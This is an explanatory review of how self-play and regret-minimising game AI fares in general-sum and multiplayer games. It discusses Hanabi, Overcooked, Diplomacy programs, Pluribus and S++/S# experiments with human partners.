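Here s is the player's strategy, t is the strategy of its training partner, and t′ ranges over the strategies of the partners the player might meet. In this game the vulnerability is 1 − 0 = 1, the player's whole payoff. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy has a vulnerability of zero.

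Regret minimisation keeps some guarantees in general-sum games. A strategy is strictly dominated if some alternative earns more whatever the other players do. Gibson proved that common regret-minimising algorithms eventually stop using such strategies, and any that become dominated once those are removed. In poker, this rules out blunders. In a small Kuhn poker tournament, a player who avoided such blunders and otherwise chose at random broke even against three equilibrium players and won the most chips overall. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, cooperation is the dominated action, so the same theorem guarantees that players eventually stop cooperating.

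Gibson also showed that a weaker form of the poker guarantee holds in games close to zero-sum. If the two players' payoffs always add up to within δ of zero, and neither player's average regret exceeds ε, then neither could gain more than 2(ε + δ) by switching from their average strategy. He tested this on a simplified hold'em with bonuses and penalties that made it general-sum, and the strategies came much closer to equilibrium than the bound guarantees. But the bound is useless for the Battle of the Sexes, where the payoffs add up to either 17 or 0. Even if we subtract a constant to center the sums on zero, δ is 8.5 and the bound is at least 17, which is more than either player can earn.

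Outside zero-sum games, the average strategy may not be the right one to use. Gibson constructed a game in which neither player has any regret but one player's average strategy is strictly dominated. He suggested using the program's latest strategy instead. In three-player hold'em, the latest strategy matched the average strategy's strength after about a tenth as many rounds of training.

### Self-play and private conventions

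Self-play can fail even when both players want the same thing. Researchers study this in games where the partners share a single score, which test coordination without any conflict of interest.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small examples to explain why self-play suits zero-sum games better than shared-score ones. In the zero-sum example, a program that prepares for its opponent's best move expects to earn 3, and it earns 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the shared-score example, a program that counts on its partner's best move expects 8, but both get only 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

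The researchers tested the idea in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve as many bowls as they can. Programs trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with a model of a human player, built from recordings of people playing together. A program that had trained with a similar model did much better with this simulated human. With real people, the pattern was the same but weaker. The program trained with a human model scored higher than the self-play programs in most of the five kitchens, though the difference was significant in only some.

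Conventions matter even more in the card game Hanabi, where partners build stacks of cards in numerical order for a shared score of up to 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own. They can tell each other only which cards have a certain color or number, and hints are limited, so experienced players make each hint mean more than its literal content. Programs do this too, and Carroll and colleagues mention some that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to signal that the partner's newest card was playable, a meaning no person would guess.

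*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduces a training method that discourages arbitrary codes. In its example, two strangers have to pick the same one of ten levers. Matching on any of nine levers is worth 1 point, and matching on the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so two programs trained separately match about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Other-play shuffles the labels of the nine equivalent levers separately for each player during training. The program can no longer rely on any of those nine, so it learns to pick the tenth.

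In Hanabi the colors are interchangeable in the same way. Programs trained with other-play scored higher with separately trained partners than self-play programs did, and in a preliminary test they also scored higher with people. But the designer has to know in advance which parts of a game are interchangeable, and people may not treat those parts as interchangeable. For example, many people would probably pick the first lever in the row, hoping a stranger would do the same.

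### Unfamiliar partners in 2025 and 2026

By late 2026, general-purpose AI could avoid most private conventions without a special training method. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave coding agents a game's rules and up to two hours to write a program that would cooperate well with programs written independently. The agents could test their work only in self-play. These are some of the scores, where an independent partner is a program from a separate run of the same method:

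| Game | Method | Score with a copy | Score with an independent partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked V2, in a kitchen where partners must form a convention during play | Self-play | 194 | −30 |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 231 | 218 |
| Yokai, a cooperative memory game | Self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Hanabi | Self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 |

In Hanabi, specialized training methods still did better, scoring up to 24.4 with independent partners. Programs written by different companies' models also worked well together in Overcooked V2 and Yokai. The models may coordinate partly because they learned from similar text. Memorized solutions are a less likely explanation, since GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six standard Overcooked kitchens and the agents also did well in two new ones.

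When the researchers asked only for the highest score with a copy, the more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between their scores with copies and their scores with independent partners. Greater capability therefore doesn't fix the weakness of self-play, and can make it worse, unless the program's designer aims for compatibility.

None of these partners was a person. The closest substitutes were Hanabi bots that imitate people's recorded games, including some from a benchmark called the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025). With those, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 19.3 and an older specialized method scored 19.7. With another bot, which follows a set of conventions popular among human players, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.9 and the older method scored 5.2. When the researchers gave Claude Fable 5.1 a written description of the conventions, its score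 rose to 20.3, almost as much as two copies of that bot score together.

So a method can do well with one stand-in for people and badly with another. Stand-ins built from recordings can also miss much of what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that models of human Overcooked players did not cover the full range of ways people divided the work.

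Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much partners in Hanabi convey beyond the literal content of their hints. For every card played, they calculated the chance that it would fail, given only the literal hints and the visible cards, and then subtracted the actual failure rate. The difference was 26.2 percentage points for pairs of people, 16.4 for people with AI partners, and −0.6 for pairs of simple rule-based programs.

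People took similar literal risks with all three AI partners in the data, but their cards failed 14 percent of the time with a partner that chose its hints by considering what the person would do next, and 34 percent of the time with one that did not. These figures come from old recordings, and two people made more than half of the human plays. More advanced programs, trained to read more into each other's hints, reached a difference of 21.7 points among themselves, so the near-zero figure for AI pairs does not apply to AI in general. But that difference does not show that people would understand these programs' hints.

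The best recent test with real people is an Overcooked experiment by Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They used self-play to train a group of partners with different habits and skill levels, then trained a new program with those partners in a wide variety of randomly generated kitchens. The new program also learned to predict what would happen next, which required it to anticipate its partner. In two kitchens it had not seen before, 73 people scored higher with it than with any of five rival programs, four of which had trained in those kitchens. The participants also rated it better than the rivals at adapting to them.

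The experiment compared AI programs with one another, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better with a human partner. Its matches were also short, at 200 time steps each. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used 2,400 steps, or four minutes, partly to give programs time to adapt to the person during a match. At that speed, 200 steps would last 20 seconds. Tests with more than one person on the team are rarer and smaller. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) included teams of two people and one AI, but had only 30 participants.

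## Tests with more than two players: Diplomacy and six-player poker

Researchers have also tested programs with people in two large games for more than two players, the board game Diplomacy and six-player poker. The payoffs in both games add up to a constant, since seven Diplomacy players share a total score of 100 percent and six poker players can only win one another's chips. Some players can still profit together, which makes both look like general-sum games. The guarantee that protects a heads-up poker program does not apply to either game, because it requires two players as well as zero-sum payoffs.

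### Adding a player who does nothing

Any two-player general-sum game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a dummy player who makes no decisions and pays for whatever the other two earn. This is the result for the 2014 study's Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.60 | 0.60 | −1.20 |
| Only player 1 defects | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Only player 2 defects | 0.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
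| Both defect | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.40 |

Every row adds up to zero, but players 1 and 2 face the same dilemma as before, with the same equilibria and reasons to bargain. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) used this construction to show that finding an equilibrium of a three-player zero-sum game is at least as hard as finding one of a two-player general-sum game. With three or more players, knowing that a game is zero-sum tells us almost nothing about whether some players have interests in common.

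Equilibrium strategies also stop being interchangeable. Brown and Sandholm's example is the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players pick points on a ring and want to be as far from one another as possible. In equilibrium they are evenly spaced, which can happen in infinitely many ways. Suppose the ring is a clock face and three players each prepare for a different equilibrium. The first goes to 12 (expecting 12, 4 and 8), the second to 6 (expecting 2, 6 and 10), and the third to 7 (expecting 11, 3 and 7). Each has played an equilibrium strategy, but the result is not an equilibrium because the second and third players are next to each other.

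### The same game with two players and with seven

Diplomacy is a stochastic game played on a map of Europe with 34 supply centers, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Each turn, all players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, then reveal them together. All units are equally strong, so a player usually needs a second unit's support to take a contested province. The supporting unit may belong to another player.

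*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles et al., 2020) gives an example in which Germany can stop France only with Italy's help. France orders a unit from Paris to Burgundy, with support from its unit in Marseilles. Germany sends one unit to Burgundy from Munich and fails, because France has two units to its one. If Italy attacks Marseilles in the same turn, France loses the support, the two sides are equal, and neither enters Burgundy.

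In the "no-press" version, which most programs have played, players cannot send messages and must show their intentions through their moves. If nobody wins outright, a common scoring rule divides the points in proportion to the square of each player's number of supply centers. Four survivors with 12, 10, 8 and 4 centers would score 44, 31, 20 and 5 percent. Seven equally good players would average 14.3 percent.

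*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) is close to a controlled experiment on the number of players. The researchers trained a program called DORA for the full game and for a popular two-player version, France against Austria, which has the same map, rules and victory condition.

DORA learns by self-play, without data from human games. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in one turn, so a neural network proposes a few dozen for each player. A second network estimates how well each player would do after those orders. DORA then uses regret matching, the rule from the poker programs, to approximate an equilibrium for that turn, and both networks learn from the result. The program also makes small changes to promising orders and keeps those that do better, to find good moves that the first network misses.

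In the two-player version, DORA played 26 games against five of the top players on a Diplomacy website, including the one ranked first. The players could practice against it as much as they liked beforehand. DORA scored 87 percent, or 78 percent after correcting for luck in its random choices. It won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73 percent as France, which wins only about a third of games between programs of similar strength.

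DORA was still far from an equilibrium strategy. Bakhtin and colleagues trained other programs specifically to beat it, and the best won 90.5 percent of the time. Self-play is a sensible method for this version of the game because in theory it leads, in the limit, to an unbeatable strategy, but DORA beat top players without coming close to one.

In the seven-player game, the researchers put one program among six copies of another. SearchBot, an earlier program that learned from human games, was one of the opponents:

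| Single program | Six copies of | Single program's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the other run | The first DORA | 3.2% |

DORA, a Diplomacy program trained by self-play, did slightly worse than average when it played against programs that play somewhat like people. Yet no other program that Bakhtin and colleagues tested could compete in a game against six copies of DORA. They conclude that self-play had probably reached an equilibrium very different from the one people play. This difference matters because an order and the support for it have to match exactly. If the other players always attack in one region and a newcomer always supports an attack in another, both moves are wasted, even though either plan would have worked if everyone had followed it.

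The comparison between two and seven players is not perfectly controlled. Seven-player games take four to five times as long and need more computation, so the researchers used a smaller network, an extra stage of training and rougher estimates. DORA may have been a weaker player in the full game. But weakness cannot explain why the two training runs did badly against each other. If one run had produced a weaker program, it should have scored below 14.3 percent and the other above. Both scored below, as we would expect if each had learned conventions the other did not share.

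The other difference is that DORA's opponents were people in one version and programs in the other. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a later seven-player tournament in which DORA played with people. It scored 13 percent over 50 games and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who had played at least five games. The result was mediocre, though not terrible, and far short of beating the top players of the two-player version.

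More self-play can even make a program do worse against players it did not meet in training. In the 2021 study, the researchers also took networks trained on human games and trained them further by self-play. The resulting program scored 36.3 percent in games with six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates, but 28.4 percent after 300,000.

### Learning the conventions from people

The successful programs for seven-player Diplomacy learned from records of human games what other players were likely to do. Three of them, SearchBot, Diplodocus and Cicero, used this information in different ways.

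*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes SearchBot, which uses a network trained to imitate the better players in about 46,000 online games. During play, SearchBot takes the moves to which this network gives the highest probability for each player and uses regret matching to find an approximate equilibrium among them. It searches only one turn ahead, on the assumption that everyone will play like the imitation network afterward.

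The search greatly improves play. One SearchBot playing against six copies of the imitation network scored 52.7 percent, while one copy of the imitation network playing against six SearchBots scored 0.9 percent. In 116 anonymous games on a Diplomacy website, SearchBot averaged 26.6 percent and ranked 17th of 901 players.

Gray and colleagues also checked whether separate runs of the search settle on incompatible equilibria, as separate training runs of DORA seem to have done. They averaged the strategies from two independent runs and found that the average was about as close to equilibrium as either strategy alone. This is reassuring, but both runs began with the same small set of humanlike moves and the same predictions about later turns, which had already greatly narrowed the range of equilibria the search could reach.

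Two leading players also tried to find SearchBot's weaknesses by playing 35 games against six copies of it. They averaged 5.7 percent, compared with 22.5 percent against six copies of the imitation network. The players had an advantage because they faced SearchBot last, after practicing on the weaker programs. But six copies of one program are also unusually compatible with one another, which worked against the players. An automated search for weaknesses scored higher than the experts, at least 42 percent, but it played against a faster, weaker imitation of SearchBot.

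Bakhtin and colleagues built Diplodocus in 2022 by bringing human data into self-play itself. Each simulated player tries to maximize its payoff minus a penalty for playing unlike a person:

payoff − λ × D(π, τ)

Here π is the player's strategy, τ is a network's estimate of what people would do, and D measures how far π departs from τ (it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities). The number λ sets the size of the penalty. The best strategy under this rule plays each move a with a probability proportional to

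τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the average payoff expected from the move.

Suppose people choose move A 90 percent of the time and move B 10 percent, but A is worth 0.20 and B is worth 0.25. With λ at 0.1, the program chooses B about 15 percent of the time, slightly more often than people do. With λ at 0.01, it chooses B about 94 percent of the time. A move that people never make has zero probability at any λ, so the program cannot adopt conventions entirely foreign to them.

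Diplodocus models the other players as having a range of λ values, so some stick closely to human habits and others mostly pursue their own payoffs. It therefore predicts that they will behave roughly like people. It plays with a low λ itself, so it is not limited to copying human play.

Two versions of Diplodocus played in the same tournament as DORA. The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants. Each game had six people and one program, and the people knew a program was playing but not which player it was. The two versions had average scores of 27 and 26 percent and ranked first and third. Three experts judged the programs' games without knowing which program was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

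The margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people. The second-ranked player averaged 25 percent over only 13 games. Diplodocus also scored about twice as much as DORA, and this comparison is more informative because the two programs' training was largely the same apart from the human data.

In the original game of Diplomacy, players negotiate in private between turns, and nothing they promise is binding. Meta's researchers built Cicero for this version in 2022 by joining a language model, which wrote and interpreted messages, to a planner that also stayed close to human play. These are the programs' results with people in the seven-player game:

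| Program | Human data | Games | Average score | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 50 | 13% | 32nd of 43 |
| SearchBot | Imitation, then search | 116 | 26.6% | 17th of 901 |
| Diplodocus (better version) | In self-play and search | 50 | 27% | 1st of 43 |
| Cicero | In planning and messages | 40 | 25.8% | Top 10% of those who played more than once |

The programs' scores are not strictly comparable because they come from different groups of players and, in Cicero's case, a different version of the game. But all three programs that used human data scored well above the average of 14.3 percent, and the one that used none did not.

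Regret minimization therefore carried over from poker as a way of searching for good moves, but its guarantee did not, because the guarantee covers only two-player zero-sum games and, as Gray and colleagues note, a few other special cases. To compensate, the programs needed a model of human play. Such a model turned a mediocre Diplomacy player into an expert one, whereas in heads-up poker it is optional and helps a program win more from weak opponents.

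### Pluribus won without human data

Six-player poker is a serious counterexample to any claim that self-play needs human data in games with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus learned no-limit hold'em entirely by self-play, using a version of counterfactual regret minimization that has no guarantee in this game. Because there is no theory of the right strategy for six players, they aimed for the practical goal of consistently beating professionals.

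Pluribus first computed a strategy for a simplified version of the whole game. This took eight days on a single 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. During play, it searches for a better strategy from the current point in the hand. It looks ahead a limited distance and assumes that each player may then follow the precomputed strategy or one of three variants that fold more, call more or raise more. A lopsided plan would do badly against at least one of these four strategies, so the search favors balanced plans. Pluribus does not adjust to its opponents' habits.

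Brown and Sandholm tested it in two ways, with professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker:

| | Five professionals and one Pluribus | One professional and five copies of Pluribus |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 13, taking turns | 2, playing separately |
| Hands | 10,000 over 12 days | 5,000 each |
| Pluribus's winnings, in big blinds per 100 hands | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Standard error | 2.5 | 1.5 |
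| One-sided p-value | 0.028 | 0.014 |

The researchers corrected the winnings for luck. In the first test, the professionals divided $50,000 according to their results. They kept the same aliases throughout, so they could study one another's habits, and the researchers did not hide which player was Pluribus. Its winnings were fairly steady over the 12 days, so the professionals do not seem to have found a weakness they could exploit.

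The statistical evidence is good but not overwhelming. Both p-values are one-tailed, meaning they measure only the evidence that Pluribus was winning. A two-sided 95 percent interval for the first test runs from about −0.1 to 9.7 big blinds per 100 hands, which just includes zero, and one of the two professionals in the second test did not lose by a statistically significant amount. Still, Pluribus would be unlikely to come out this far ahead in both tests if it were no better than the professionals.

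The first test matters more for a comparison with Diplomacy because Pluribus played alone against five people who had learned the game from other people. DORA did badly in that position. If self-play had taught Pluribus conventions that only its own copies used, it should have done badly too.

Anthony and colleagues offer part of an explanation. In poker, players often fold early until only two remain, and the rules prohibit collusion. In Diplomacy, two-player situations are rare and alliances are crucial. Brown and Sandholm (2019) report in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that the professionals were asked not to collude intentionally. The request ruled out cooperation that could have profited two of them at a third's expense.

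### Games that split into pairs

MacQueen and Wright asked when a strategy learned through self-play has low vulnerability, meaning that it earns almost as much with new players as it did in training. They proved a theorem based on the idea that some many-player games resemble a set of two-player games.

Their starting point is a polymatrix game, in which each player is really playing a separate two-player game with every other player but has to use the same strategy in all of them. With three players, player 1's payoff is

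u₁(s₁, s₂, s₃) = u₁₂(s₁, s₂) + u₁₃(s₁, s₃)

where u₁₂ is the payoff from the game with player 2 and u₁₃ the payoff from the game with player 3. MacQueen and Wright concentrate on games in which every one of these pairs is zero-sum, or at least has payoffs that add up to a constant.

In such a game, low regret again leads to a Nash equilibrium. Learners in self-play may come to coordinate their moves, but this doesn't matter because the value of any fixed strategy for player 1 depends on how often players 2 and 3 each make each move, not on which of their moves occur together. Since the payoffs add up to a constant, the players' actual earnings cancel, as in the proof for heads-up poker. If n players each have an average regret of at most ε, no player can gain more than nε by switching from their average strategy.

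But an equilibrium can still leave a player vulnerable, as a game called Offense-Defense shows. Player 0 either relaxes or defends. Players 1 and 2 each attack either player 0 or the other attacker. Attacking player 0 takes 1 point from them if they are relaxing and nothing if they are defending. If player 1 attacks player 2 while player 2 attacks player 0, player 1 takes 1 point from player 2, and vice versa. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, neither gains anything.

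Suppose player 0 relaxes while the other two attack each other. Everyone gets 0, and this is an equilibrium. If player 1 attacks player 0 instead, player 1 gains 1 point from player 0 but loses 1 to player 2. But if players 1 and 2 both attack player 0, each gains 1 point and player 0 loses 2. Player 0 was safe only because the other two were attacking each other. So two players can profit by changing their strategies together, even though the game between each pair is zero-sum.

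MacQueen and Wright rule out this kind of weakness with a condition they call subgame stability. The players' equilibrium strategies must also be close to an equilibrium in each pair's own game, meaning that neither player could gain more than a small amount γ there by switching strategies. Offense-Defense fails this condition badly, because in the game between players 0 and 1, player 1 could gain a full point by attacking, so γ is 1.

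When γ is small, the two-player guarantee applies to each pair. Each pair's payoffs add up to a constant, so an opponent who can gain at most γ by changing strategy can reduce the player's payoff by at most γ. Opponents can't do more damage by working together, because each affects only their own game with the player. The player's total loss to the n − 1 opponents is therefore at most (n − 1)γ.

Few real games split perfectly into pairs, so MacQueen and Wright allow the payoffs to differ by up to δ from those of a game that does. The bound then becomes

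vulnerability ≤ (n − 1)γ + 2δ

The error δ counts twice because it can affect both what the player earned in training and what they earn later. In Offense-Defense, n is 3, γ is 1 and δ is 0, so the bound is 2 points, exactly what player 0 loses.

The game needs to split into pairs only among the strategies that players actually use. In Bad Card, another of the paper's examples, a player who calls with a bad card wins 1 if both opponents fold and loses 1 otherwise. No sum of two separate payoffs, one for each opponent, can reproduce this, because one opponent's choice changes the result by 2 if the other folds and has no effect if the other calls. However, the opponents always hold good cards in this situation, and folding a good card is a blunder that regret minimization eventually eliminates. Once nobody folds a good card, the game splits perfectly into pairs.

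### Leduc poker and a tiny Hanabi

Six-player hold'em is far too large to check these conditions directly. MacQueen and Wright instead used a three-player version of Leduc poker, which has eight cards and two rounds of betting. They trained CFR+ by self-play 900 times from different random starting points, in 30 batches of 30. For each batch, they searched for a game that splits into two-player games, one for each pair of players, and has nearly the same payoffs as Leduc when strategies from that batch are played against each other.

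On average, δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004. By the formula, a player should then lose at most 2 × 0.004 + 2 × 0.009, or 0.026 chips per hand, against players from other training runs in the same batch. The bounds were on average about two and a half times the largest actual loss. The strategies were also close to equilibrium, since no player could gain more than 0.013 by switching. An earlier study had reported 0.130 for a similar method, so self-play works better in this game than researchers had thought.

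The analysis was repeated in a tiny three-player version of Hanabi. One player sees which of two hands has been dealt and sends one of two signals. If the other two both guess the hand correctly, all three score 1. Either signal can stand for either hand. Some training runs settled on one code and some on the other, so players from different runs could lose their entire payoff when they played together. With δ at 0.5, the formula correctly allowed for a loss of 1.

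These experiments show that the conditions can distinguish a game where self-play transfers from one where it doesn't. They are weaker evidence about Pluribus, because none of the opponents was a person and the strategies in each Leduc batch were fairly similar, so it is not surprising that they did well against one another. MacQueen and Wright only conjecture that good Texas hold'em players, whether human or machine, stay in a part of the game that nearly splits into stable pairs.

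### Which games should behave like poker

If the conjecture is right, how well self-play transfers depends on how the players affect one another, not on how many there are. It should transfer well when each opponent affects a player more or less separately, what one gains the other loses, and no group could profit by changing its behavior together. Six-player poker without collusion plausibly comes close to meeting these conditions, especially once most players have folded.

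Diplomacy does not split into separate two-player games. MacQueen and Wright did not calculate δ or γ for it, but the Burgundy example has the same structure as Bad Card. France takes the province unless both Germany and Italy act, so its payoff from that turn cannot be the sum of one game with Germany and another with Italy. In Bad Card, the problem disappears because only a blunder causes it, whereas good Diplomacy players win by combining forces.

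The theory also does not guarantee high earnings, because a program can have low vulnerability and still earn little. A program that has learned in self-play to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma has no vulnerability, because no new partner can make it earn less than it did in training. By this measure its strategy transfers perfectly, even though it defects against partners who would have cooperated.

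## What changes when repeated general-sum games become large

Diplomacy has more players, more states and far more possible moves than the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of these differences makes a repeated general-sum game harder in a different way. A program may cope with one but not another, so if it plays Diplomacy badly, any of them could be the reason.

### How strategies multiply

In a game with two players and two actions, a rule that depends only on the previous round assigns an action to each of that round's four possible outcomes. This gives 2⁴, or 16, possible rules, leaving aside the opening move. They include tit-for-tat, GRIM and always defecting.

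Now suppose the game has ten states, each player has two actions in every state, and a rule depends on the current state and the last pair of moves. The rule must cover 10 × 4 = 40 situations, which gives 2⁴⁰ possible rules, or about a trillion. If the rule also depends on the state in which the players made those last moves, there are 400 situations and about 10¹²⁰ rules. Crandall estimates that the number of rules is generally around 2 to the power |S||H|, where |S| is the number of states and |H| is the number of histories that a rule distinguishes.

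Adding players has a similar effect. In a game with one state and two actions, each player can choose from 256 rules based on the previous round if there are three players, and from about 10⁷⁷ if there are eight.

A player also learns less about each situation. In 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player sees 50 of the partner's moves spread over four situations, or about 12 for each. If a round of the ten-state game passes through three states, the player sees 150 moves spread over 40 situations, or fewer than four for each.

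These counts overstate the difficulty, because most of the trillion rules are senseless or equivalent in practice. A player who can think of a few sensible arrangements only has to learn which one the partner will accept. S++ works this way, so a growing number of states hampers it less than it hampers a program that learns a separate move for each state.

### A favor in the morning, returned at night

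In Crandall's power network game, for example, players need a long plan within each round. Each round is a day, during which two players share a limited supply of electricity. Each player has ten tasks, which are worth different amounts and can run only at certain hours. If the players try to use more electricity than is available, a blackout stops their tasks. The game has 2,033 states, which depend on the hour, the stored electricity and the tasks available.

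A single task accounts for about half the total value of each player's tasks. Player 2's best task is worth 22.2 points and has to run early in the morning, which is possible only if player 1 puts off one of its tasks. Player 1's best task is worth 20.2 points and has to run in the last hour of the day, which is possible only if player 2 has just given up a task worth 5.7. If player 2 refuses, player 1 can retaliate the next morning by not putting off its task.

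A program can enforce this arrangement only if its moves depend on what happened the day before. Crandall tested CFR, the method behind the poker programs, and a model-based learner. Both ignored past play, because tracking it along with the current state would have made the game too large for them. When either program played a copy of itself, neither copy ran its best task. Two copies of CFR averaged 17.6 points a day, while two copies of S++ averaged 32.2.

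In heads-up poker, a program can ignore earlier hands and keep its guarantee, which makes the game much smaller. Ignoring earlier play in the power network removes the threats that make cooperation possible. The difficulties of size and mixed interests are therefore linked, because shrinking the game this way makes mixed interests harder to handle. Kang's argument that predicting a partner's next move is not enough also applies to the power network, because player 1 gets nothing back for the morning's favor until the end of the day.

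S++ can cope because each of its leader strategies combines a plan for the whole day with a threat to enforce it. Crandall tested S++ and nine other programs in 500-round matches of the power network, the Block Game and a maze version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. S++ had the highest average payoff in all three games, but CFR earned the most over the first 50 rounds of each. Crandall explains that CFR's shortsighted arrangements are easy to establish, while better compromises take longer. People in these experiments usually played only about 50 rounds, so S++'s advantage in larger games may come too late to matter with them.

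### Cooperation without a label

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one of the two actions is cooperation, but no single move in the Block Game is cooperative by itself. A player who collects all the squares, the most valuable set, may be exploiting their partner or taking their turn in a fair rotation, and an observer can tell which only by looking at several rounds.

Crandall and colleagues acknowledge that "cooperation" is vague outside well-known games, so they used the Nash bargaining solution to define it. In the Block Game, this means taking turns with the squares, which gives each player an average of 25 points. By that standard, two players who each settle for 18 points every round never cooperate, although neither takes advantage of the other.

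*Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* counts both arrangements as cooperation, calling the first "efficient" and the second "aloof". In its experiment, 20 pairs of people played a version of the Block Game for 15 rounds. None of the ten pairs who had to stay silent took turns with the squares in consecutive rounds, and most settled on aloof cooperation. Pairs who could talk often took turns, and participants in that group earned $1.08 a round, compared with $0.67 for the silent group.

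The silent players would have risked little by making the offer. In the Block Game's original points, a player who leaves the squares to the partner gets 10 instead of a safe 18, a loss of 8. If the partner returns the favor, each player gains 14 points over the safe arrangement every two rounds, or 98 points over 14 rounds. The offer is therefore worth making if there is even an 8 percent chance that the partner will accept and keep to it.

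Some players may not have noticed the better arrangement. One pair agreed at the start to alternate between the red and blue sets, which pays less, and never checked the sums, even though they could talk. Silent players also couldn't explain that a sacrifice was meant as an offer, and the researchers suggest that a partner might have taken it for weakness. Players are much less likely to overlook an arrangement in a four-cell table.

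### More partners and hidden moves

In a two-player game, a player who responds to defection by no longer cooperating punishes only the defector. In a group, the punishment often falls on everyone. Suppose eight people are contributing to a common fund and one stops. If a second person stops in protest, the six who are still contributing lose money too, and they may mistake the protest for another defection.

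Hidden information makes it hard to tell a dishonest partner from an unlucky one. Suppose a player sees the partner's move correctly 90 percent of the time. Over 20 rounds, a partner who always cooperates will appear to defect twice on average, and one who defects in a fifth of rounds will appear to do so about five times. If the player loses trust after four apparent defections, they will wrongly distrust the honest partner 13 percent of the time and miss the dishonest one 20 percent of the time. If the moves were visible, a single defection would identify the dishonest one.

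Crandall and colleagues avoided both problems in their experiments with S#. They also left the study of games whose payoffs change from round to round, as payoffs do in most real relationships, for future work.

### People in the maze and the Block Game

*Learning to Interact with a Human Partner* (Oudah, Babushkin and colleagues, 2015) tested people in two games that are larger than a payoff table but still manageable. One was the Block Game. In the other, two players start in opposite corners of a maze and have to reach each other's corner. The gate on the shortest route lets only one of them through, but a second gate on a slightly longer route lets both through. The payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 16 points if both use the second gate and 7 if both try for the first. If only one tries for the first, that player gets 22 and the other gets nothing.

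The researchers ran two experiments, each with 48 people. Participants played 54 rounds of the maze and then 51 rounds of the Block Game, with one partner throughout each game. In the first experiment, participants could not talk and did not know whether their partner was a person. In the second, pairs of people could talk freely, and S++ spoke through a small robot but ignored anything people said to it. The table gives the number of pairs, out of 12, that had reached the most cooperative outcome by round 50. The half counts appear to be matches that the researchers split between two outcomes.

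| Pair | Maze | Block Game |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, silent | 3 | 2 |
| Person and S++, silent | 5 | 1.5 |
| Person and CFR, silent | 0 | 0 |
| Two people, talking | 12 | 7 |
| Person and S++, which comments on past rounds | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Person and S++, which also announces plans | 9.5 | 9 |

In the silent experiment, Oudah and colleagues found no clear difference between what people, S++ and CFR earned with human partners. Yet CFR never reached the most cooperative outcome in either game, and 11 of its 12 maze matches ended in mutual defection. Matching what people earn with silent strangers is therefore an easy standard to meet, even in these larger games.

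In the second experiment, people did much better, and S++ came close to them only when it announced its plans. Its comments on past rounds made little difference, perhaps because a partner can learn from praise or anger how a round went but not what to do next. S++ did worse than people in the maze and better in the Block Game, but with 12 pairs of each kind, either gap could easily be due to chance.

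Crandall and colleagues report the same pattern in their 2018 study. S++ did not usually establish cooperation with people in these larger games. An early version of S#, which sent messages but did not use any from its partner, established it more often.

S#'s messages become less precise as games grow. In a four-cell game, S# can name the exact moves it proposes. In the Block Game, a plan is a series of moves, so S# only proposes to "cooperate" or says who should get the higher payoff, and the partner has to work out the rest. People managed this with nine blocks. In a game with hundreds of fair arrangements, two players could agree to cooperate and still have different plans in mind.

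### When S# had only 15 rounds

S# did worse in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, where it controlled a robot that played 15-round matches with 45 people. When the robot gave no signals, the players cooperated in only about 25 percent of rounds, even counting aloof cooperation, while silent pairs of people had cooperated in most rounds.

To find out whether people were reacting to the robot itself, the researchers had ten more participants play a silent match with a person who was secretly following S#'s instructions. The results were similar to those with the robot. Fights, in which players ruin each other's sets, were significantly more common than between two ordinary participants. Players also cooperated less, though this difference was not quite significant. S#'s strategy therefore seems to be the main cause.

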